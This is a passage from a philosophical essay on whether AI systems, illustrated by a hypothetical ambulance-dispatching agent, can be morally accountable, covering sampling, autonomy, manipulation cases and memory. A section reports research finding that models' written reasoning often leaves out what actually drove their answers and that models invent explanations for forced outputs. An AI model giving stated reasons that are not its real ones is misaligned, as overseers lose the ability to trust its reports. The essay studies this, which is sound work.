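5. Therefore, language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality, or being about something, can be intrinsic or derived. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one. Her thought has intrinsic intentionality because it is about a dog without anyone interpreting it. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, Keshet says, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake.

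Self-attributed action is action that an agent regards as its own. For example, someone who promises to help a friend move house can later tell whether she kept the promise and recognise that keeping it was her responsibility.

Keshet thinks that free will requires acting for reasons and regarding one's actions as one's own. He doesn't think it requires our choices to be unpredictable or uncaused, so he doesn't object to language models being deterministic, and he thinks that adding randomness to them would not help. To judge this part of his case, we need to know where randomness enters a language model.

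### How a language model produces its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the dispatcher runs on a language model that has just written "Ambulance 4:", and the next token can only be "send", "hold" or "ask".

1. The model converts the text so far into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, using settings that it learned in training.
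2. The calculation gives every possible next token a score. Let the scores be 2 for "send", 1 for "hold" and 0 for "ask".
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to each score and dividing by the total. For "send", this gives *e*² ÷ (*e*² + *e*¹ + *e*⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 67%. "Hold" gets 24% and "ask" gets 9%.
4. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities.
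5. It adds the token to the text, and the whole process starts again with the longer text.

Engineers can adjust the draw by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A lower temperature makes the leading token more probable. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "send" to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. Engineers can also limit which tokens are in the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. In the example, either keeping two tokens or setting the threshold at 90% rules out "ask". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so there is no random draw.

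Keshet is right that the draw in step 4 isn't a choice. If the dispatcher sent the ambulance only because of the draw, it didn't choose to do so any more than a roulette wheel chooses a number. But anything that resembles weighing reasons would have to happen when the model calculates the scores, or over many rounds of writing and rereading. Switching to greedy decoding removes the draw but leaves those calculations unchanged, so it would be odd if the switch turned a system that cannot choose into one that can.

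The random draw often has little effect on which token comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model trained to act as an assistant, was about its next token. Its median uncertainty was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text. An uncertainty of 0.02 nats is about what results when one token has a 99.7% probability and another has the rest. When they asked a model to "think of a food", it had largely settled on a topic before writing its first token. This is some evidence that models settle on an option, though output can be predictable without any commitment behind it, as a clock's is.

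Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting the next token in human text, without sampling. This is true of the first stage, but developers often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If Butlin is right that sensitivity to what an output is good for makes something an agent, this later training matters a great deal to whether these models are agents.

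### Commitment, meaning and ownership

Keshet supports his first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's action expresses a commitment, and only the deceiver is to blame. Carelessness is harder to fit in, because we blame the careless nurse even though she had not committed herself to anything. Keshet could reply that her carelessness shows how little her patients' safety matters to her. That is plausible, but it makes "commitment" mean something close to what Watson calls attributability. A program might then have commitments just by consistently giving some things more weight than others.

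The requirement of intrinsic intentionality is more controversial because it conflicts with two popular accounts of belief. According to interpretationism, to have beliefs is to behave in patterns that beliefs would make sense of. Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it but does not make those beliefs meaningful for the system. An interpretationist would deny that there is anything more to having beliefs, so Keshet is restating the disagreement. He has a stronger argument if he presses the obvious worry that a thermostat's behaviour also makes sense if we say it believes the room is cold.

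Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of how it interacts with perception, other mental states and behaviour. Keshet objects that having the same inputs and outputs as a thinker does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. A program that looked up every response in an enormous table could produce the right outputs without the right internal states.

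Suppose the dispatcher's records list ambulance 4 as free, but its engine has broken down. The dispatcher assigns it to a call, gets no confirmation from the crew, corrects the record and sends another ambulance. Unlike a thermometer, which does nothing with its own reading, the dispatcher uses its record to decide what to do, and an error in the record can lead it to act wrongly. So in a sense the dispatcher has made a mistake, even if no human ever looks at the record.

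Keshet might still say that the record means nothing *to* the dispatcher. If he means that the dispatcher feels nothing, he is now arguing about consciousness, which a later section covers. Semler points out that ordinary beliefs do not seem to involve any feeling. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it does not feel like anything to her.

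Another possibility is that the dispatcher's states lack the right connection to the world. Keshet draws on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get their meaning if they are connected only to other symbols. This is a serious problem for a model that has learned only from text, and Keshet thinks models with access to images and sound still rely mostly on text. The problem is less serious for a dispatcher that receives data on each ambulance's position and whether it arrived.

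Keshet also claims that there is no evidence that language models attribute actions to themselves, but experiments with "prefilled" answers suggest otherwise. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters asked Claude models for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically said it was an accident. When the experimenters also added the model's internal representation of "bread" to its processing of the original sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed that the word was intentional and made up an explanation. Adding the representation only after the forced word did not have this effect.

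The model thus seems to check its output against a record of what it was going to say. Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama. By replacing its internal record of the question, they could make it report that somebody had tampered with an answer it had written freely. This worked at some point in the process for all eight subjects they tried, although the prompts were simple and the model was much less capable than the best available.

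Being able to tell one's own words from someone else's is only part of ownership. The friend who promises to help with the move also treats the promise as binding on Saturday morning. Keshet notes that a model may argue in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even the evidence for self-knowledge is patchy. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. But models' judgments about whether sentences are grammatical match their own internal probabilities no better than they match other models'.

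Agents that work over many steps are a harder case for Keshet's argument. He says that reasoning models may write several candidate answers and select one by its likelihood, its consistency or a score that somebody else defined, without recognising reasons as reasons. That description fits a system that takes a vote among ten answers. Long and colleagues describe other kinds of system. MuZero learns a model of a game and uses its predictions to plan. ReAct, which is built around a language model, alternates between writing a plan and acting on it, so it can gather information as it goes. If the dispatcher looks up a route, learns that the bridge is closed and chooses another ambulance, and its written plan really produces that choice, then the plan guides its behaviour much as the repaired causal theory requires.

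### Whether stated reasoning drives what a model does

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. Researchers have tested whether this text affects what the model then does, or only gives a reason that would make sense of the action but didn't cause it.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, which is another program they can use. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe could predict its choice with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then pushed the internal activity towards the opposite choice. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of the actions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A similar push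 in an unrelated direction flipped none.

The model's written reasoning often supported the choice it was pushed towards. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model said it couldn't play music. When pushed towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

A probe that predicts a choice early may be detecting that the question makes one choice likely, rather than a decision the model has already made. The pushing experiment is better evidence because changing the supposed decision also changed the action that followed.

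Written reasoning seems to affect the answer more on harder problems. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of question. Their probes predicted the answer before the models wrote any reasoning, usually with a score above 0.9, but on logical deduction they scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning generally helped most on those questions, so the models were probably working out the answer as they wrote.

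Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains of thought, altered one step and made the model continue from there. If the text guides the answer, a wrong step should often produce a wrong answer. For the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, it did so in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Only the mathematics alterations were numerical, so Jia and Mu also made numerical changes in harder arithmetic problems, where the rate was 64.5%. On easy problems the model mostly ignored the altered step and answered correctly.

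Two studies from August 2026 also found decisions that form during reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that reasons about whether to intervene or stay silent. For most of the chain of thought, a probe predicted the decision little better than was possible from the text alone, but its score rose to 0.976 at the end. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) looked at unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3-4B, one of the two models that Esakkiraja and colleagues had studied. A probe could barely detect these calls before the reasoning began, with an average precision of 0.083 out of 1, but it reached 0.676 by the end. So the same model may make some choices about tools before it reasons and others while it reasons.

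Text that affects the action may still leave out what mattered most. Jia and Mu cite an experiment in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Training may contribute to this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its reasoning 10 to 14 percentage points less faithful without making its answers less accurate. It also cites a comparison of 12 openly available models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

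Most of these experiments used small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Even if the results held for larger models, language models could still make decisions. A judge who makes up her mind before writing her opinion has still decided the case. The pushing experiments suggest that something inside the model plays part of the role of an intention. The results are stronger evidence against answerability, which requires an agent to give its real reasons.

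An inquiry could check whether the dispatcher's stated reason was its real one. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the dispatcher wrote that it sent the ambulance to the ankle injury because the chance of a cardiac call was only 30%. The inquiry could rerun the night with a forecast of 90%. If the dispatcher still sent the ambulance to the ankle injury but gave a different reason, the low forecast was probably not its reason the first time.

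### Removing the capacities from the dispatcher

Suppose we replace the part of the dispatcher that decides with a coin toss and leave the rest, including its forecast and its knowledge of the rules. The coin lands heads, so the ambulance goes to the patient with the ankle injury and the cardiac patient dies. The family could blame whoever installed the coin toss, but it would make little sense to blame the dispatcher, because nothing it knew could have affected the decision.

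A fixed rule has the same effect if the dispatcher cannot depart from it. A human clerk who always serves the longest-waiting caller could still be to blame if the rule left someone in danger, because she could have seen the danger coming and broken the rule. Accountability depends on the capacity to decide, so someone who has that capacity can be accountable even for following a rule without thinking.

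Suppose the dispatcher can decide again, but is disconnected from the radio and from everyone who might read its output. It decides to send the ambulance to the ankle call, but no message goes out, and a night clerk happens to send the ambulance there himself. We might think badly of the dispatcher for what it would have done, but it isn't accountable for the death. If the clerk had been following its recommendation, the dispatcher would have acted by recommending. A dispatcher that could have answered the cardiac call and chose not to would also be accountable for doing nothing, if it could be accountable for anything.

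The capacities to decide and to act therefore both seem necessary, though a system need not use them every time. The test can't separate them completely, because an intentional action already involves settling on something. They must also connect in the right way. In the version with the crash, the dispatcher has both capacities but isn't to blame, because a fault sent the ambulance.

### Thermostats and chess programs

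Being able to decide and act is not enough to make a system accountable. A chess program is a better example of this than a thermostat, which turns on the boiler when the room is cold without comparing options. The program comes much closer to deciding because it represents the available moves, predicts the replies, settles on a move and changes its plan when the opponent makes an unexpected one. On a functionalist or interpretationist account, it may have beliefs about the position and a desire to win.

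Suppose a prankster connects a chess program to a hospital, so that capturing a particular knight cuts the power to a ventilator. The program captures the knight and a patient dies. It decided to take the knight and did so intentionally, but it didn't decide to cut off the ventilator, just as the man who turned on the light didn't decide to alert the burglar. It also wasn't careless like the nurse, because it can represent only chess positions and had no way to find out about the patient. If we added the ventilator to what it represents, it could predict the power cut as reliably as a checkmate. It would still take the knight if that were the best chess move, because nothing in the program makes a patient's death count against a move.

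## Whether goals given by a designer can be the system's own

The chess program captures the knight because it is trying to win, and it is trying to win because somebody built it that way. Many people think this already rules out accountability. Their argument goes like this:

1. Other people put a system's goals there.
2. Goals that other people put there are not the system's own.
3. An agent is accountable only for acting on goals that are its own.
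4. Therefore, the system is not accountable.

The first premise is true of the dispatcher, whose designers wanted a program that would get ambulances to patients quickly. The other two are harder to assess because it is unclear what makes a goal someone's own.

### Autonomy and second-order desires

Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, or self-government. Self-government requires much more than the autonomy on Floridi and Sanders's list, which a kitchen timer has. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes operational autonomy, which is moving by oneself, from motivational autonomy, which is acting on goals one has set oneself. A self-driving car has operational autonomy. The objection is that no program has motivational autonomy.

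According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often include two kinds of condition. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense their own. A woman raised in a cult to serve its leader may plan competently, but we may doubt that her devotion is authentic. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Accountability could require only basic autonomy, because hardly anyone would be accountable if it required the ideal.

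The best-known account of authenticity comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt is most concerned with second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a will he does not want to have. Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

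Suppose the dispatcher sent the ambulance to the ankle injury because it gives extra weight to people who are already on the line. On Frankfurt's account, this preference is the dispatcher's own if it has examined the preference and wants to keep acting on it, no matter who put it there. A dispatcher with no attitude to the preference is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, however well it allocates ambulances.

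One problem is that people don't approve of all their own desires and traits. Someone can be ashamed of her temper and still be to blame for shouting. Another problem is that whoever planted a first-order desire could also have planted the second-order desire. If the second-order desire needs a third-order desire to support it, the third will need a fourth, and so on. Some philosophers stop this regress by adding a condition on how the person came to have the desire, which makes it matter again that the dispatcher had designers.

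### The comparison with an oppressive upbringing

Formosa and colleagues think that an autonomous agent must set its own goals, choose from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and be able to examine and revise its values. They illustrate the second requirement with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They argue that current AI systems meet none of these requirements and resemble people shaped by oppressive conditions, because training and feedback impose "values" on the systems, which cannot critically revise them.

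The comparison is not enough to exempt AI systems from accountability. A man whose parents raised him to despise a minority may have had little chance to question that attitude, and may deserve less blame for his cruelty, like the person from "squalid circumstances" in Watson's example. But few of us would treat him like the bear. If AI systems resembled him, they would be less blameworthy than other agents but still accountable. To exempt them altogether, Formosa and colleagues have to rely on the claim that AI systems can't revise their values at all.

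Some of their factual claims are now out of date. They describe language models as reactive systems that cannot adapt to new contexts or learn from events in real time. Agents built on such models can now learn and change their plans as they work, as the dispatcher did when it found the bridge closed. Other claims have held up better. A person usually still supplies the overall task. A model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) also normally stay fixed while people use it, so a lesson from one task does not change its values in the next. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of whether future AI could wholeheartedly identify with values it shares with us, but it also requires that a system can develop its character by adjusting its weights as it interacts with the world.

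*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI has "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values", because an AI system does not produce its own components as an organism does and can at best form goals that serve a goal its user has set. Programs and organisms do differ in this way, but accountability probably does not depend on it. The bear produces its own components and is not accountable, and a nurse is accountable for ignoring professional standards that she learned from other people.

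### The reply from human upbringing

If a machine's goals can't be its own because they came from elsewhere, then humans are not accountable either, since nobody chooses their genes, parents or first values. In their 2020 survey, Behdadi and Munthe describe this argument as a reply to anyone who excludes machines from moral agency for having designers.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that programming is more like manipulation than upbringing. They think a robot could have every capacity a moral agent needs and still not be responsible, because engineers gave it its character. Their argument rests on the claim that designing an agent always deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires, which Gudmunsen (2023) calls the "Design Hypothesis" in *Artificial Moral Agency*.

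Philosophers were already debating manipulation because they wanted to know whether people can be responsible if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think they can. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes the cases that opponents use against compatibilism.

- **Sweet Sally** is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, is surprised, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. The case is Alfred Mele's.
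- **Ernie** is also Mele's invention. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she assembles a zygote that will grow into Ernie, who will deliberate and then bring the event about.
- **Professor Plum** kills White in four different stories by Derk Pereboom. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning selfish just before he decides. In the second, they program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, he picks up the same selfishness from the society he grows up in. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

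In all four stories, Plum can respond to reasons and his desires fit together in the way Frankfurt requires. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first story and that no two neighbouring stories differ in a way that matters. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth story either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

Compatibilists can give a "hard-line" reply, which accepts that the manipulated person is responsible, or a "soft-line" reply, which finds a relevant difference between that person and the rest of us. Michael McKenna takes the hard line and reasons from the fourth story back to the first. He says that an open-minded person should not begin by assuming that the ordinary Plum of the fourth story isn't responsible, and that if the stories really don't differ, she should keep an open mind about the first Plum too.

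The dispute about machines concerns the second and third stories. Engineers program a machine much as the neuroscientists program Plum, while humans get their values from the people around them. Anyone who holds humans accountable but exempts all machines because of their origins has to explain why programming removes accountability and growing up in a selfish society does not.

### Structural and historical accounts

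On a structural account of autonomy, only the agent's present organisation matters. Frankfurt holds that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". He therefore has to accept that Sweet Sally is responsible for the murder, which many people find hard to believe. On a historical account, how the agent came to be organised that way also matters. Sally is not responsible, because the psychologists overrode her own values.

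Two of the main defenders of historical accounts do not think these accounts exempt every designed system from responsibility. John Martin Fischer thinks Plum is not responsible in the first story because the selfish reasoning isn't his own, but that in the second story it is his own, even though other people programmed it. Mele thinks compatibilists should accept that Ernie is responsible, because Diana did all her work before he existed and so had no earlier values of his to override.

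If Fischer and Mele are right, it matters when the designers intervened. A dispatcher that engineers built from scratch is like Ernie. One that had worked for years with settled priorities before a manager retrained it to favour the current caller would be more like Sally.

Language models are hard to classify because developers train them in stages. The later training would resemble what happened to Sally only if the model already had its own values after learning to predict text. If it had only learned to imitate many kinds of writer, the later training may have given it its first values.

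### Gudmunsen's account of designed agents

Gudmunsen thinks Ernie is not responsible and looks for a historical condition that explains why, starting from an idea of Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. They define the "causal source" of an action as the earlier factor most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. If a woman decides to go home and goes, her decision is normally the source, because she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. On this account, the source of Ernie's action is what Diana did.

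Gudmunsen restricts this to sources that are other agents' actions. Without the restriction, a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes might not be responsible, because the pothole might have the most reliable connection with the crash, yet the driver is still to blame. Under the resulting condition, "Agentless Sources", one cannot be responsible for an action if its causal source is something another agent did. The other agent need not have intended the result. If Diana foresaw that implanting the zygote would also change how Ernie's mother behaved twenty years later, she manipulated the mother too, even if she had no interest in changing her.

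Ordinary people meet this condition for most of what they do. Parents influence their children, but most adult actions come from the person's own reasoning, evolved drives such as hunger, or chance. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth may fail it. Designed systems usually fail it too, because they have no evolved nature to weaken the connection between the designer's choices and the system's actions. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system is autonomous. The Design Hypothesis is still false, because a designer could set up an environment in which programs evolve and let evolution shape their goals. Random design could also work in principle, though Gudmunsen doubts it would produce a coherent agent.

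De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is just like Sally except that a freak electromagnetic storm changed her values. Gudmunsen accepts that someone transformed by such a storm would still be autonomous, and compares her to people who have the bad luck to grow up in Nazi Germany. The account therefore has the awkward consequence that Natalie could be to blame for killing her neighbour when Sally is not, although they woke up with the same values and deliberated in the same way.

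Designers may also not be the causal source of everything their systems do. Diana knows what Ernie will do in thirty years, whereas developers often do not know what a model will do next. If the dispatcher would have held the ambulance back had the chance of a cardiac call been 90%, its own weighing of the forecast is plausibly the source of its decision. Gudmunsen could reply that the designers made it weigh forecasts that way and would have built it differently if they had wanted another result. This reply is convincing if they chose the weight, but less so if the system learned it from thousands of old call records without anyone knowing, since the weight may then have no reliable connection with any particular choice they made.

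### Whether language models have stable values

Before asking where a system's values came from, we need to know whether it has any. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then tried to assign each outcome a number so that the model would prefer the outcome with the higher number. The numbers fit the choices of more capable models better, and the preferences stayed similar when the researchers translated or reworded the questions.

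In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit numbers to a fixed set of choices, so their test uses new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. In the dispatcher's case, the versions might be an ambulance reaching a cardiac patient in 30 minutes, 20 minutes, and so on down to 4. A set of seven versions passes if the model never becomes less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improves.

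For the three sizes of GPT-5.4, between 25% and 54% of the sets passed when the model answered without reasoning first, and between 58% and 74% passed when it reasoned. The largest version did worse than the middle one either way. The test is strict, because one dip from 50% to 48% fails the whole set, but it is also lenient, because a model that always chooses the alternative passes without showing any preference among the seven versions. The improvement with reasoning is the more interesting result for autonomy, because it suggests that a model's choices are more consistent when it reasons first.

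In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that preferences also depend on the task. They gave five models the same choices, either with no writing task or while asking them to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. With a change of that size, a dispatcher that treated one missed cardiac call as equal to 100 delayed ankle patients when writing its log might treat it as equal to 250 when writing a press statement.

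Some of this may be because the video script required the model to speak as the person making the video. A human ghostwriter would also express different preferences for different clients. This explanation works less well for differences between short and long answers, since writing at greater length is not obviously a reason to value different things. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values in a model's short answers and those in its long ones.

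These experiments test first-order preferences and provide little evidence about whether a model wants to have them. Some studies are not designed to find attitudes behind the output. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), for example, defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model's text can express.

There is some evidence that models can revise their moral judgments. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave a language model moral dilemmas, added details such as personal relationships and social pressure, and asked it to reconsider. The model changed its answers in response to new information and to inconsistencies in its earlier ones. Porter takes this as evidence of a kind of free will. But changing an answer under social pressure can be a sign that the model has no firm values, and Porter's test would count it as a success. A better test would check whether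 the model revises its judgment when given a good reason and keeps it when only pressured. Even then, a change within one conversation would not show that the model can revise the values it starts the next one with.

### Where the dispatcher's preference came from

The dispatcher's extra weight for people already on the line could have several origins. Assume that it has examined this preference, endorses it, and could give it up for a good reason. The accounts then disagree about whether the preference is its own:

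| Origin of the preference | Frankfurt | Fischer and Mele | Gudmunsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers wrote it in from the start | Own | Own | Not own |
| It emerged from training on old call records, and nobody chose it | Own | Own | Probably not own |
| A manager's retraining replaced earlier, settled priorities | Own | Not own | Not own |
| A power surge replaced earlier, settled priorities | Own | Not own | Own |

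Formosa and colleagues would reject the assumption, at least for current systems, because they think such systems cannot examine and revise their values in the way it requires. If they are right, the dispatcher has no attitude to its own preference and is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, so his account no longer supports treating the dispatcher's goal as its own either.

Only Gudmunsen's account treats design from scratch as a reason to exempt the dispatcher, and it has the drawback of blaming Natalie and excusing Sally. Having a designer is therefore a weak reason to deny that a goal is the system's own, even if the designers also deserve some of the blame. Unstable preferences are a more serious obstacle for current language models. If the dispatcher favoured the caller on the line when writing its log and the likely cardiac patient when drafting a press statement, it would be hard to say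 which preference it had endorsed.

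## Remembering what one did

The inquiry into the ambulance decision may not begin for months. By then the dispatcher may have deleted its old records to save space, or the ambulance service may have updated the program. If the dispatcher's memory contains nothing from that night, it isn't obvious that there is still anything to hold accountable.

Memory might do three different jobs for accountability:

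- **Identity.** Memory might be what makes the agent people blame the same agent as the one that acted.
- **Answering.** An agent might need memory to tell an inquiry what it did and why.
- **Learning.** An agent that retains nothing from a mistake will probably make it again.

Memory loss can affect one of these jobs without affecting another. A man who loses all memory of last week after an operation is still the same man, but he can't explain why he missed an appointment on Tuesday. A later section covers learning together with the correction of mistakes.

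### Kinds of memory

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, and accountability may depend on some of them more than others.

| Kind | What it retains | Example in a person | Example in the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | What one is using at the moment | Holding a phone number in mind while dialling it | The details of both patients while it compares them |
| Factual (or "semantic") | Facts | Knowing that ice is slippery | Knowing that a heart attack is more urgent than a sprain |
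| Procedural | Skills and habits | Knowing how to ride a bicycle | Knowing how to turn a call into a priority |
| Episodic | Particular past events as things one went through | Remembering a fall from the bicycle | Perhaps its log of the night |

The dispatcher's log is a doubtful case of episodic memory. A woman who reads in her old diary that she quarrelled with her brother in 1995 learns a fact about herself, but may still not remember the quarrel. The dispatcher might always relate to its log this way. If episodic memory requires having felt something during the event, the dispatcher has none, because it is not conscious. On a less demanding reading, a log would count if the dispatcher made it at the time, recorded the action as its own, and included what it took into account.

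The removal test gives a clear result for three of the four kinds of memory. Without working memory, the dispatcher could not compare the two patients. Without factual memory, it would not know that one of them was likely to die, and without procedural memory, it could hardly do anything. In each case, the dispatcher would no longer be accountable because it would lose the ability to decide or act.

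Episodic memory is harder to judge because a person can lose it and keep much else. *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes the best-known example, a man known as K.C. who had a serious accident in 1981. Craver and Rosenbaum (2018), in *Consent without memory*, point out that some people with severe episodic amnesia keep their intelligence but cannot remember any event from their lives or form new memories of events. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, reject the idea that such people live only in the present. The next section discusses how people with episodic amnesia make choices about the future.

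Craver and Rosenbaum ask whether someone with this condition can consent to take part in an experiment. She might understand the risks and agree, but not know an hour later that she had agreed. Similarly, if she promises to help a friend move house and then forgets, she isn't to blame for staying at home, unless she could have written the promise down. So an agent does need some record of its past to be accountable for breaking a promise. The ambulance decision was different, because everything the dispatcher needed was in that night's calls and the forecast.

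### Locke and the brave officer

John Locke gave memory a much larger role. In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he argued that someone is the same person who did an earlier act if her consciousness reaches back to it. Roughly, he meant that she is aware of the act as her own, just as she is aware of what she is doing now. He called "person" a "forensic" term because we use it to decide who should answer for what. If a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, entered a cobbler's body, the person who woke up would be answerable for what the prince had done, but not for what the cobbler had done.

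Locke accepted that his view excuses people who have really forgotten what they did. He thought courts were right to punish a man for what he did while drunk, even if he says he remembers nothing, because they cannot tell whether he is lying. He thought that on Judgment Day, when nobody can hide anything, no one would have to answer for what he knows nothing of. But we can blame the drunk man even if he has really forgotten the whole evening, because he knew what drink does to him and drank anyway.

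Thomas Reid published the most famous objection in 1785. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view:

1. The officer is the same person as the boy, because he remembers the flogging.
2. The general is the same person as the officer, because he remembers capturing the flag.
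3. So the general is the same person as the boy, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.
4. But the general is not the same person as the boy, because his consciousness does not reach back to the flogging.

The last two statements contradict each other. Identity carries over from one step to the next, whereas remembering does not.

Later philosophers repaired Locke's account by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. The general remembers being the officer and the officer remembered being the boy, so the general is the boy. This removes the contradiction, but it also gives up Locke's view that forgetting an act excuses a person from accountability for it. The general is now the person who robbed the orchard, even though he remembers nothing about it. That matters much less for an orchard robbed sixty years ago than for a murder.

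### *Madison v. Alabama*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) concerned a prisoner in nearly this position. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985 and spent most of the next three decades on death row. He then had several strokes, including major ones in 2015 and 2016, and doctors diagnosed vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing. The psychologist who testified for him agreed, and added that Madison knew what an execution was but not why Alabama wanted to execute him. A psychologist appointed by the trial court thought Madison could discuss his case accurately and seemed to understand his situation.

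The Court had already held that a state may not execute someone whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding the reason for his execution. It now had to decide whether forgetting the crime was enough to meet this test. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, answered that it was not, because the test is about understanding, not memory. "Moral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment," she wrote. Most people don't remember their first day at school, but if your mother told you that the school had sent you home that day for hitting a classmate, you would have no trouble understanding the story. In the same way, someone who blacked out during a crime and later learned what he had done could see why the state wanted to punish him.

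Memory loss can still matter if it combines with other problems. A prisoner might be unable to take in new information, or might forget it so quickly that nobody could get him to understand his crime and sentence for any length of time. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Madison was in either position. It sent the case back to the Alabama court, which might have wrongly assumed that only delusions, not dementia, could make a prisoner unfit for execution.

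The case is evidence against Locke, but weaker than it may seem. By the time of the hearing, Madison's own lawyer had accepted that memory loss alone was not enough, so nobody was defending Locke's position. The three dissenting justices objected mainly that the lawyer had changed his argument after the Court agreed to hear the case. The Court was also deciding only whether the state could carry out a punishment, and nobody suggested that Madison was no longer the man who fired at the officer.

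Madison's memory loss is a more serious problem for answerability than for accountability. Other people could tell him what he had done, but not what he had been thinking. If the officer's family had asked him why he did it, he would have had to guess, just as they would. They could still blame him, and he could still apologise if he understood what the apology was for.

A language model that keeps no notes between conversations resembles the prisoner who quickly loses new information. The inquiry could explain the ankle call and the death to it, and it might discuss them intelligently during that conversation. If the family came back the next day, someone would have to explain everything again. The model could follow an accusation, but its apology would mean very little to the family because it would not remember apologizing the next day.

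### Moral judgment without episodic memory

Madison had his memory when he killed the officer and lost it later. To find out whether someone needs episodic memory at the time of acting, we have to look at people who make moral decisions without it.

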